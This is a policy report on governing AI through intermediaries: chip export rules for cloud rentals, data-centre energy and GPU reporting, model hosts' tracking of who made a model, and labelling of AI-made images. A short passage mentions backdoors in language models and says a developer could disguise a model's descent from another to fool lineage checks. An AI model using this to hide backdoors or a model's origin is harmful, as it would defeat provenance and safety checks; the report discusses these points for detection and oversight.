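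Ownership can also be split. Suppose four Chinese investors each hold 24 per cent of a company in Dubai. Together they own 96 per cent, but none is its parent. None would have met the 25 per cent ownership threshold in the 2024 proposal, although any who ran the company would still have counted. Under the November rule, data centres should look for any direct or indirect ownership, so a thorough check should find all four. But the licence requirement depends on the location of the headquarters or of the ultimate parent, and this company's headquarters are in Dubai. The data centre would have found a warning sign and would then have to decide whether it needed a licence.

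The rule also covers customers that train or provide models for companies from the restricted countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Japanese firm that trains a model for a Chinese carmaker could therefore bring its data centre under the rule. The data centre would see that its customer is Japanese and that the chips are in use, but it would need to know about the customer's contracts to find the carmaker. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give data centres the right to ask for this information. Customers may also refuse to share it, for the same reasons of privacy and confidentiality that critics raised in 2024.

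The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that split off from a Chinese games business. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, and that American officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get around the export rules. Nvidia said it had found no evidence of diverted chips. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, says the government has reportedly wanted to add Megaspeed to a list of restricted companies. These are allegations, and the public evidence doesn't show who used the chips. If Chinese customers rented them before November 2026, the legal question would be whether the rentals broke any rule in force at the time.

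### Whether renting out a chip is an export

For years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that export rules do not apply to providing computing capacity. It gave this advice in January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. Cloud companies around the world relied on this advice.

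The bureau can defend the November rule without abandoning that reasoning, because on paper the rule controls chips and how their owners use them, which export law has long allowed. The regulations define an "in-country transfer" as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country, so a Norwegian data centre that switches its chips from a French customer to a Chinese one can be making a transfer even if the chips never move. The bureau calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

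This argument is weaker for arrangements that began before the rule. If a data centre has served the same Chinese customer since 2024, neither the user nor the use of its chips has changed, and it is hard to identify the export or transfer that needs a licence. The bureau still requires these data centres to apply for a licence within 90 days. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift.

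The bureau also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. A rule from October 2023 required a licence to export chips "for an entity" from China, wherever the chips were going. The bureau now says that this covers any data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the earlier rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster describes these claims as "contestable". If many of these rentals had been violations since 2023, the bureau could have said so in its warning of May 2025, but it described AI training for Chinese customers only as a red flag. Companies may now hesitate to give the bureau records of past customers, since those records could be evidence against them.

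Congress has considered giving the bureau clearer authority. In mid-January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The bill would let the government control remote access to restricted technology through cloud services. The bureau had supported it, apparently because officials thought they needed a new law, according to WilmerHale. The bill had not become law when the bureau issued its rule. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to start again.

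This history gives a company facing a penalty a good argument that the rule is unlawful, though it isn't proof, since Congress may pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export control law from the usual court review of agency rules, so judges may not consider the question until the bureau penalizes someone.

John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a way to close loopholes that China had used for years. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split within the government.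 The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the threshold or the checks.

Enforcement abroad depends mainly on control of the chip supply. The bureau can't easily inspect a data centre in another country against its owner's wishes, but it can cut the owner off from future American chips. It has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export controls. The threat of losing access to chips is strong for a data centre that needs Nvidia's next generation, but weaker for a broker that owns no chips and can set up a new company under another name.

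## Data-centre operators reporting energy use and chip stocks

A data-centre operator knows how much electricity and water its building uses because it pays for both, though it may struggle to find out who is behind a customer. A developer that rents part of the building can't measure those totals. The European Union already requires operators to report them, Malaysia plans to, and two bills before the US Congress would require large AI sites to do so. But a building's total doesn't help much in working out how much energy one AI model uses unless operators and developers agree on how to divide it.

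### The EU's reporting scheme

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, adopted in 2023, requires operators of data centres with an installed computing load of at least 500 kilowatts to report yearly. EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a guide from the European data-centre trade association, explains that operators report by 15 May on the previous calendar year, either to a European database or through a national platform. The first reports, covering 2023, were due in September 2024.

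Operators report the site's total electricity use, the part its computers used, and its use of water, waste heat and renewable energy. They also report floor area, data traffic and a measure of server capacity. Dividing total electricity by the amount the computers used gives *power usage effectiveness* (PUE). A PUE of 1.2 means that for every 100 units of electricity the computers use, the site uses another 20 for cooling, lighting and power conversion.

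The duty covers large data centres of every kind, so the database doesn't show which ones train AI models. The measure of server capacity might have helped identify them, but the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by outside consultants, warns that the measure may not capture the performance of servers built around graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI work.

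The consultants received data on 770 sites from the first round, about 35 per cent of the 2,199 they estimated to exist. Germany supplied 335 out of 456 and Ireland 18 out of 123, while six countries supplied no usable figures. The 35 per cent is only a rough guide to how many operators obeyed the law, because the estimate of 2,199 relied heavily on a voluntary online directory and the consultants couldn't tell how many of those sites were above 500 kilowatts. Only about 600 of the 770 reports came from sites known to be above that size.

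Some operators reported late or had trouble with the software, and some governments were slow to set up their systems. Other operators may not have had the data. More than half of the reporting sites were *colocation* data centres, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own servers. The operator of such a site may not know how its tenants' servers perform, and its contracts may forbid it to share what it knows. Operators were also under little pressure to report. In *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*, the Green Web Foundation said it knew of no consequences for those that sent nothing.

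The reports that did arrive contained many errors. The consultants judged the data from 76.8 per cent of participating sites reliable. Some of the other reports implied that a site had run at full power for more than the 8,760 hours in a year. The consultants suspected typing mistakes and confusion over units, and planned automatic warnings for operators as they enter their figures. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* reports that Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which worked on the study, said no clear picture of energy consumption had emerged.

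Automatic warnings would catch careless operators more easily than dishonest ones, because they mostly compare an operator's figures with each other. If an operator reported half its actual total electricity use and half the amount its computers used, its reported PUE would still look normal. To catch this, the authorities would need a figure from someone else, such as the site's electricity supplier.

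Outside checks will matter more once the figures affect a site's reputation. In September 2026 the Commission proposed grading data centres from A to G using the reported data. According to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), a site would need a PUE of 1.15 or less for an A and would get a G above 1.9. The first labels are expected from 15 August 2027, according to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026).

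### The American bill on large AI sites

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2026* (2026) would cover sites that train or run AI models and have a power capacity or peak load above 50 megawatts. Their operators would report every year to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on electricity and its sources, water, local pollution, noise and electronic waste. The EPA would publish the reports, except for confidential business information. Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán introduced the bill as H.R. 9183 on 8 June 2026, and Senator Ed Markey introduced a Senate version, S. 4727, the next day.

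The bill's threshold is 100 times the EU's, although the EU counts only the power of the computing equipment. Only 55 of the 770 European sites in the first round were above even 10 megawatts. The bill would therefore leave out most data centres but probably include many that train the largest models.

The reports would cover "carbon intensity per task" and the electronic waste from a model's whole life, but a building's operator can't measure all of this. A colocation company, for example, doesn't know what tasks its tenants' servers perform. The bill places the duty on whoever "operates" an AI data centre, without saying whether that means the owner of the building or the tenant that runs the chips, so the same electricity could be reported by both or by neither. A group convened by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal body for measurement standards, would work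 on common methods.

A similar bill in 2024 would have made reporting voluntary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The new bill would let the EPA fine an operator whose report is more than six months late, but it sets no amount and gives the agency no extra money. Neither version had become law by late November, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, when Democrats take control of the House.

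### Why the EPA asks both fuel suppliers and large emitters

The EPA already collects data from both ends of a supply chain. Its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program covers more than 8,000 direct emitters and suppliers in 47 categories, according to EPA (2026). J. J. Keller's *EPA extends 2025 GHG reporting deadline* (2026) explains that a facility generally must report if it emits at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in a year. A supplier of fuel or industrial gas must report if its products would produce that much in emissions when burned or released.

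Suppliers' records can cover people whom the agency could never ask individually. A refinery's petrol ends up in millions of cars, so its sales records are a much better source of data than the drivers. But a cement works releases carbon dioxide from heated limestone as well as from fuel, and fuel suppliers have no record of the limestone. Reports from large emitters also show where the gas enters the air.

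Suppliers' and emitters' reports overlap. Suppose a company sells natural gas that will release 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and one power station burns enough of it to release 600,000 tonnes. Adding the two reports would give 1.6 million tonnes, although only 1 million reached the air. The EPA therefore keeps suppliers' figures separate from emitters' figures. Local gas distributors also deduct the gas they deliver to very large customers, which in this example would leave 400,000 tonnes for homes, shops and small factories. They can do this because gas meters record how much each customer received.

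In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the programme's 47 categories, according to NAM's *EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future* (2026), an article from a manufacturers' association. The agency has not made a final decision. National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026) reports that the EPA has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, from March 2026 to October 2026 and then to 10 March 2027. On 22 October, two environmental groups sued over the second delay. Reports on 2026 emissions are still due on 31 March 2027, so the duty remains in force.

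The EPA said it needed that delay because it had to consider more than 50,000 comments on the proposal and its reporting software wasn't ready. The agency, which would also have to build and run the new system for AI data centres, has lost nearly a quarter of its staff since January 2025.

### Malaysia's plan to count chips

On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a new law would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He later limited the chip disclosures to GPUs under US export controls, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported. The government expects to put the bill before Parliament in 2027.

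Malaysia's government has very little of this information. It doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, and its rules haven't required data centres to name their end users (The Straits Times, *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*). On 1 December Johari told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", and said he had asked the United States for a list (The Straits Times, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*).

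A count of imports would let officials check for missing chips. Since July 2025, American AI chips have needed a permit to leave Malaysia. If a data centre imports 5,000 chips and obtains permits to send 500 abroad, 4,500 should still be in the country. If an inspector finds 3,800 and no record of sold or scrapped chips, 700 are missing. Without serial numbers, however, a company could borrow chips from another site for the day of the inspection. Johari did not say whether operators would have to report serial numbers or whether officials would inspect sites.

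Electricity use is a weak substitute for counting chips. Suppose one kind of chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, and a newer kind draws 2 kilowatts. A steady 10 megawatts could supply about 7,000 of the older chips or 5,000 of the newer ones, and many more of either if they were often idle. The site may also contain GPUs outside the American controls, which use electricity but won't appear in the chip reports.

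A data centre's owner may also know little about the chips inside it. Johari said some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs and later re-exported them. In such cases the tenant is the importer, and the owner can report the chips only if the tenant declares them.

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Megaspeed, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre owned by YTL. YTL said that reports of its data centres helping to transfer chips to Chinese customers were "completely untrue", and that it supplied space, power, cooling and connectivity. If the New York Times is right, YTL's electricity records could be accurate without naming the company that used the chips.

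### What a site total hides

A hypothetical site draws 100 megawatts for all 8,760 hours of the year, so it uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh). It has three tenants, and the figures include each tenant's share of cooling and other overheads.

| Tenant | Average power | Electricity in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | 45 megawatts | 394 GWh |
| Cloud company | 35 megawatts | 307 GWh |
| Bank | 20 megawatts | 175 GWh |
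| Whole site | 100 megawatts | 876 GWh |

A grid planner needs the site total, because the local power lines have to supply the whole building, whoever uses the electricity. The planner also needs the peak, which is a good reason to collect the maximum load as well as the yearly total. A site that uses 438 GWh in a year might draw 50 megawatts all the time or 100 megawatts half the time, and the second pattern needs twice as much capacity.

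The 876 GWh figure would badly mislead anyone who wants to know how much energy the developer's latest model took. The developer used less than half of it. It also rents 30 megawatts at a second site, which adds 263 GWh and brings its total to 657 GWh. If it trained the model at the first site over 90 days, using an average of 20 megawatts, the training took about 43 GWh, or 5 per cent of that site's total.

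### Dividing the electricity between models

The EU AI Act covers the same electricity through developers, whose technical documentation under Annex XI includes each model's energy use. A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The Energy Efficiency Directive collects data by building and the AI Act by model, so officials can't compare the two without rules for dividing a building's electricity.

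The rules would first need a method for dividing the overheads. The invented site has a PUE of 1.2, so its computers use 730 GWh and its overheads, which are cooling and other equipment, use 146 GWh. The developer's computers use 45 per cent of the 730 GWh, or about 329 GWh. If the operator divides the overheads in the same proportion, the developer's total is 394 GWh. But AI servers use a lot of power in a small space, so the developer might occupy only 30 per cent of the floor. Dividing the overheads by floor area would reduce its total to 372 GWh, a difference of about half the energy used in the 90-day training run.

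Neither method is obviously fair. The European Commission study notes that colocation sites often design their cooling for the most demanding customer, so other tenants' equipment may receive more cooling than it needs. Dividing the overheads in proportion to electricity use assigns those tenants part of the overhead created by someone else's requirements. A regulator could accept this for simplicity, as long as every operator uses the same method.

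The developer also needs the operator's PUE. The developer's own meters might show that its servers used 36 GWh for the training run, which comes to 43 GWh once this site's overhead is included. Without the operator's figure, the developer might use an average from the EU reports, which is 1.21 for sites above 10 megawatts and 1.47 for those between 2 and 10. The second average would give about 53 GWh.

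It is harder to decide which work counts towards a model. Suppose the developer's 394 GWh consists of 43 for the final training run, 60 for experiments and failed runs, 25 for generating training data, and 266 for answering users. The model's energy cost is 43 GWh if only the final run counts, and 128 GWh if the experiments, failed runs and data generation count too. Annex XI refers to the energy consumption "of the model" and doesn't settle this, but the Act lets the Commission set a common calculation method. If the failed runs also contributed to a second model, the method would have to divide their energy between the two models to avoid counting it twice.

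An operator could give each tenant a yearly statement of its share of the site's energy use, much as employers give workers a copy of what they report to the tax office. All the shares, including one for empty space, would have to add up to the site's total, so an operator couldn't understate one tenant's use without overstating another's. The developer would then divide the energy use on the statements from all its sites among its models. The AI Office could check that the models' figures, plus the energy used for any work that belonged to no model, matched the total on those statements.

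Any company that resells computing power would also have to issue a statement. If the cloud company in the example rents half of its servers to a second developer, it would have to issue one for that half. Some tenants would object, because competitors can estimate how much a developer is training from its electricity use. Sending the statements only to the regulator and the tenant, and publishing only the site's total, would deal with most of that objection.

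When a developer owns the whole building, its electricity supplier could confirm the site's total but not how much went to each model.

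## Model hosts and the identity of a model's maker

A model host has the finished model, which a data-centre operator doesn't. It knows when the file arrived and how often people have downloaded it. It often doesn't know who made the model, because the largest hosts accept uploads from anyone and rely on uploaders to say who the maker is.

### Open repositories, cloud catalogues and private services

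An open repository lets anyone upload a model for others to download. The largest is Hugging Face, which held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026). GitHub, a general site for sharing software, also holds models, and Civitai specialises in models that generate images.

A cloud catalogue, such as Amazon's Bedrock, offers models that the cloud company has chosen and runs on its own machines. A private service runs a model that a customer supplies. Hugging Face sells such a service and also runs its repository, so a regulator needs to look at each service separately.

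| Host | What it knows about the maker | What it knows about use |
|---|---|---|
| Open repository | An account name, an email address and the uploader's description | Number of downloads, but nothing after that |
| Cloud catalogue | Usually the developer's real name, often through a contract | Which customers use the model and how much |
| Private service | Who pays, but not necessarily who trained the model | Volume of requests from one customer |

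Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Some of them work for the company, and they used internal data to count each user at most once a day. Even so, downloads are a poor measure of use. Some software automatically downloads an old model every time its developers run a test, while an insurer might download a model once and use it for a million customers. The insurer would also keep its copy if the host later deleted the model.

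### What happened on Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai

In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied how three open repositories dealt with harmful uploads. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned a language model on more than 130 million posts from an abusive section of the forum 4chan. He had the model post more than 30,000 messages there and then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The company had no policy for this. Its chief executive first proposed keeping the model available with more warnings and without the feature for trying it online, but staff eventually blocked all access.

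Nobody had to find out who had made that model, because Kilcher had published a video about it. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that appeared to imitate Xi Jinping singing, because the licence of the software behind it banned political uses. The company at first concealed part of the removal request and later said that the request came from the rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not tell whether officials had applied pressure. Chinese authorities had asked GitHub to remove similar voice tools in 2021, and GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide.

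In 2019 the creator of DeepNude, which made fake nude pictures of women, withdrew it after an outcry. Other people rebuilt the model and uploaded it to GitHub. GitHub removed these versions, but several copies were still on the site in autumn 2023. Some programmers who worked on another tool, for swapping faces in videos, used anonymous second accounts, which was unusual on GitHub because programmers there normally want credit for their work.

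Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. By late 2023 it had banned sexual images of real people, and human moderators checked new images from any model marked as representing a real person or a child. But uploaders did the marking themselves, so anyone who wanted to make abusive images could avoid the check by leaving the model unmarked. When Civitai began removing models, users downloaded their favourites first. The company later offered paying members storage that would keep a model available to them even after the site deleted it.

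Gorwa and Veale see hosts as a possible "regulatory access point" through which a government could influence thousands of small developers at once. They suggest that hosts scan descriptions for warning signs, employ staff to look for harmful models, and recognise only licences with enforceable terms. They also propose "evidence packs", standard forms that set out what a complaint must show about a model's abilities or misuse. Outside experts could then do some of the assessment, and developers would have a right to appeal. Gorwa and Veale doubt that hosts can do all this alone, since Civitai reportedly had fewer than ten employees.

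Hugging Face grew from about 300,000 model repositories in August 2023 to roughly ten times that number in 2026. In May 2025, Civitai banned models that depict real people, after pressure from payment companies. Gorwa and Veale had described most hosts as falling outside both AI law and platform law. Since then, the European Union has clarified who is responsible for an uploaded model, and California has passed a law that covers hosts directly.

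### How the maker disappears

An account name may belong to a company, a student or a group of strangers. For models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues could not assign a country to the makers of models that accounted for more than half of downloads. They attributed 33.8 per cent of downloads to models from unaffiliated users and 23.8 per cent to models from international or online groups. A regulator might therefore not know which government to ask for help.

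Many people also download a model and upload it again under their own account. The new copy is often useful because they may have *quantized* it, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs on a smaller computer. Three groups that repackage models in this way, including one linked to the app LM Studio, received more than 22 per cent of recent downloads. The user sees the repackager's name first and may never look for the developer's.

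A *merge* combines the weights of two or more models, so it can have several makers. Modified models can also form long chains. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that one IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, counting the IBM model as the first. Someone using a model from the last generation would have to trace four links to reach IBM.

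Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parent, but the field is optional and nobody checks it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that, of 1.92 million models, 29.6 per cent had a parent listed and 7.1 per cent had training datasets listed. Many of the blank parent fields are probably omissions, because most uploaders lack the money to train a model from scratch. The field is correctly blank for models that were trained from scratch, since they have no parent.

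Documentation gets thinner as people modify models. Laufer and colleagues found that 67 per cent of models had a model card, and the median card was 238 words long. A modified model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of modified models had cards containing phrases such as "automatically generated". Licences changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 pairs of parent and modified models, mostly from restrictive to permissive, which sometimes broke the parent's terms.

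The most popular models also come with less information about their data than they used to. Trained annotators working for Longpre and colleagues checked 2,875 heavily downloaded models. The share of downloads going to models whose training data was disclosed and available fell from 79 per cent in 2022 and earlier to about 39 per cent by 2025. The share going to models with no documented licence rose from 17 to 31 per cent.

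There is less evidence about how often recorded parents are wrong. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) explains that developers often fill in the parent's name by hand, or their software exports a reference that matches no public model. Where a model's parent was recorded in two places, however, the names agreed. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) adds that re-uploads by third parties can break the link to the parent without anyone intending to deceive.

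These gaps affect safety as well as credit. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. One method of finding backdoors compares a model with its parent, and it works less well without the parent's weights. The insurer in the invented example might therefore be unable to check the start-up's model properly if the start-up had not named the parent model.

### Reading parentage from the weights

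Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model usually still resembles the model it was made from. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that reads a small sample of a model's weights and compares it with samples from 37 well-known models. The tool takes about two minutes for a model with 7 billion weights.

The tool can also estimate the proportions of each model in a merge. Suppose two weights are 1.00 and 2.00 in the original model, 1.10 and 2.00 in its derivative A, and 1.00 and 2.20 in its derivative B. If the merge has 1.07 and 2.06, the tool subtracts the original values and gets changes of 0.07 and 0.06. The first is 70 per cent of A's change and the second is 30 per cent of B's, so the merge is 70 per cent A and 30 per cent B. Subtracting the original matters because A and B are otherwise so alike that many different mixtures would fit almost equally well. In practice,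 the tool uses about 500,000 weights for each type of component. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

In a test on 15 real models, the tool found the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and made no false match in 107 other comparisons. The result is promising, but the test was small and run by the tool's own makers, and zero false matches in 107 comparisons is still compatible with a false-match rate of nearly 3 per cent. The tool also cannot detect that a model was trained on another model's answers, because no weights pass between them, and a determined developer could disguise the resemblance.

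In July 2025 an anonymous group accused Huawei of copying one of Alibaba's Qwen models, reporting a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in its weights and those of Huawei's Pangu Pro model. Unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying, and the group's analysis disappeared from the web. A model host could have repeated the analysis, since it has the files and no stake in either developer, but no other neutral body was in a position to do so. Even a correct match identifies only the parent model, not the person who modified it.

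### Who answers for an uploaded model in the EU

The AI Act places duties on a model's provider but does not settle who is responsible after someone else modifies the model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address this gap. The Commission says the guidelines are not legally binding but will guide its enforcement.

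A developer that puts its model on someone else's repository remains the provider, according to Freshfields. The host does not become the provider by storing the file. BCLP notes that uploading a model to a public hub counts as placing it on the EU market, even if downloads are free. When several organisations develop a model together, their coordinator may be the provider, depending on the case.

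A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification, unless the original poses systemic risk, in which case the company must meet all the duties for systemic-risk models. If the company cannot know or estimate the original's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original poses systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists both numbers.

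If the invented start-up's chips were H100s, its month of fine-tuning took about 2 × 10^24 operations, as calculated earlier. The start-up is a provider if the original model took 5 × 10^24 operations, which sets the limit at about 1.7 × 10^24, but not if the original took 10^25, which sets it at about 3.3 × 10^24. If the original poses no systemic risk and nobody knows its training compute, the start-up would pass the replacement limit after about half a day of fine-tuning, so one developer's poor documentation can give another developer legal duties.

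Most modifiers will not have these duties, since fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the threshold and merging takes almost none. Five developers in a chain could each add 10 per cent of the original compute and, on a literal reading, none would become a provider, although together they would have added 50 per cent. The original developer is then responsible for a model that it may never have seen. Developers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so many popular parent models may lack full documentation until then.

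The host's own legal position depends mainly on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. Gorwa and Veale explain that a host is not liable for illegal content until it has specific knowledge of that content and fails to act quickly. A complaint about a photograph can provide that knowledge, because a moderator can look at the photograph. Proving that a model can produce illegal images may require experiments, so it is unclear when a host has the required knowledge about a model.

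The Act's strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and GitHub reported only 11 to 12 million in 2023. The Act requires online marketplaces to collect the names and addresses of businesses that sell to consumers, but this would not normally cover someone giving a model away. Authorities can order any host to hand over account details, but only those it already has, which for an open repository may be just an email address.

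### California's rule for hosts

From 1 January 2027, California will prohibit a hosting platform from knowingly making available a generative AI system that does not make the disclosures state law requires. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that the rule covers any website or app that lets California residents download a system's source code or weights, whether or not they pay. The rule would therefore apply to open repositories, but not to a cloud catalogue or private service that only runs models. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to AGORA. A bill to rewrite the law was still pending in August 2026.

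The required disclosures include a hidden mark in AI-made images, video and audio, so the rule doesn't cover text-only models. It is less clear whether it covers small developers. The law requires marks only from services with more than a million monthly users. If the host's duty has the same limit, most hobbyists' image models can stay online; otherwise, a host may have to remove a very large number of them.

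The word "knowingly" creates another difficulty. Separate software often adds the mark after the model has made the picture, and anyone who downloads the model can delete that software. A host that never tests its models could argue that it doesn't know which ones lack marks. A detailed complaint would weaken that argument, so evidence packs would help here too. The rule does not require the host to find out who uploaded the model.

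### What a regulator should ask of hosts

A regulator could make hosts verify and report the identity of everyone who uploads a model. This would reveal the start-up's legal name, but it would also produce a huge number of reports on models that few people use. Longpre and colleagues found that more than half of Hugging Face's 1.88 million models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 2,875 models their annotators studied accounted for about half of all downloads. A duty limited to popular models would therefore be far less work, but it would start only after a model had spread. It would also miss a model that needs only one user, such as one built to make fake nude pictures of a particular woman.

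Open-source developers have good reasons to object to routine identity reports. Someone who makes a satirical model of a head of state may need to stay anonymous. Similarly, a developer who contests a copyright removal request on GitHub must identify themselves and may then face a lawsuit. These objections are weaker if the host keeps a developer's identity private unless an authority orders its disclosure for a particular account.

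Critics also say that identity checks don't work. Meta at first gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone soon shared it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central host. At least one newer marketplace, Shoggoth, was designed to resist removals. Checks would not stop people willing to use such services, but they would affect developers who want a large audience, since most users look for models on the big sites. Even there, a verified account would often belong to a repackager, and the report would name the wrong company.

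Requiring hosts to refuse undocumented models would be less useful. A third of models have no card, but Laufer and colleagues found that most of these have no recorded relatives, and that modified models nearly always have a card, even if it is only a few words long. Uploaders could meet the rule with automatically generated text or by naming a false parent model. Small volunteer projects would have more paperwork, and people who wanted to hide something could move to a less careful host, which is the weakness Kraakman identified in gatekeepers. A documentation requirement makes more sense for cloud catalogues, which already choose their models and can ask the developer for details.

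The most useful duty would be to preserve and show parentage. A host could:

- record the parent automatically when someone copies or fine-tunes a model on its service
- compare each new file with those it already has, and link exact copies to the earliest upload
- show whether the uploader declared the parent or the host detected it
- keep these records after removing a model.

This check wouldn't require anyone's identity documents. At two minutes each, checking 2.9 million models would take 100 computers about 40 days, and small hosts could use a shared tool. The main objection is that the host might wrongly accuse a developer of copying. Even an error rate of 0.1 per cent would falsely label about 2,900 models. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore have their tool report only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another model, and report no result when the evidence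 is weak. A host should do the same, and let the developer reply on the model's page.

In the invented example, these records would lead from the insurer's copy to the start-up's page and then to the original developer, but they would not include the start-up's legal name. A regulator could get the name by ordering the host to disclose the account details or, if those were false, by asking the reseller that took the start-up's payment.

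## Platforms that label and check AI-made content

The model host's records help little once someone posts a picture made with a downloaded model. In the invented example, the social network showing the flooded street has only the picture file and the account that posted it. If the app that made the picture left a mark in the file, the network can tell viewers that AI was involved. In tests published in March 2026, five large platforms labelled between 14 and 67 per cent of the AI-made posts they received. The European Union, California, China and India now have rules on marks and labels, but they divide the duties differently.

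### From the generator to the viewer

A *visible label* is text or a logo that people can see on the picture or next to the post. *Metadata* is information stored in the file alongside the picture. A *watermark*, in the technical sense, is a pattern of tiny changes to the picture that software can detect but people don't notice. People also use the word for the logos that some video apps stamp on clips, but those are visible labels.

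The best-known standard for this kind of metadata is Content Credentials. Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and three other companies began developing it in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). An industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), now oversees it. A label based on the standard reaches the viewer in five steps:

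1. The image generator writes a short record of how it made the picture, including the generator's name.
2. It calculates a *hash* of the picture, a number that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the record or the picture has changed since.
4. The user saves the file and uploads it to a platform.
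5. The platform reads the record, keeps or removes it, and decides whether to show a label.

The signature protects the record against forgery but not against deletion. If someone paints out part of the picture, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. If someone deletes the whole record, the file looks like any other picture. People can delete the record by accident. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported that a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, kept its record when the user pressed the download button but lost it when the user right-clicked and chose "Save as". A screenshot doesn't include the record either.

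A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the picture. But a platform can find it only with the right detector, and each company may use its own. In October 2025, OpenAI and Google both had detectors for their invisible marks but, according to the Post, offered neither to the public.

### How three modest failures leave most posts unlabelled

Suppose people upload 1,000 AI-made pictures to a platform that relies on metadata. The rates below are invented.

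| Step | Share that passes | Pictures left |
|---|---|---|
| The generator attaches a mark | 90 per cent | 900 |
| The mark survives saving and upload | 30 per cent | 270 |
| The platform shows a label | 80 per cent | 216 |

Viewers see a label on about 22 per cent of the pictures, even though nearly all the generators marked their output and the platform labelled most of the pictures in which it found a mark. If the platform labelled all of those pictures, the share would rise only to 27 per cent. If instead 90 per cent of marks survived the upload, it would rise to 65 per cent. A regulator therefore needs to know where the marks disappear before deciding whom to press.

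A second mark gives the platform another chance to detect a marked picture. If a watermark survived 70 per cent of uploads, independently of the metadata, the platform would find at least one mark on 79 per cent of marked pictures (1 − 0.7 × 0.3). It would then label about 57 per cent of all the pictures. The real gain would probably be smaller, since heavy editing can destroy both marks.

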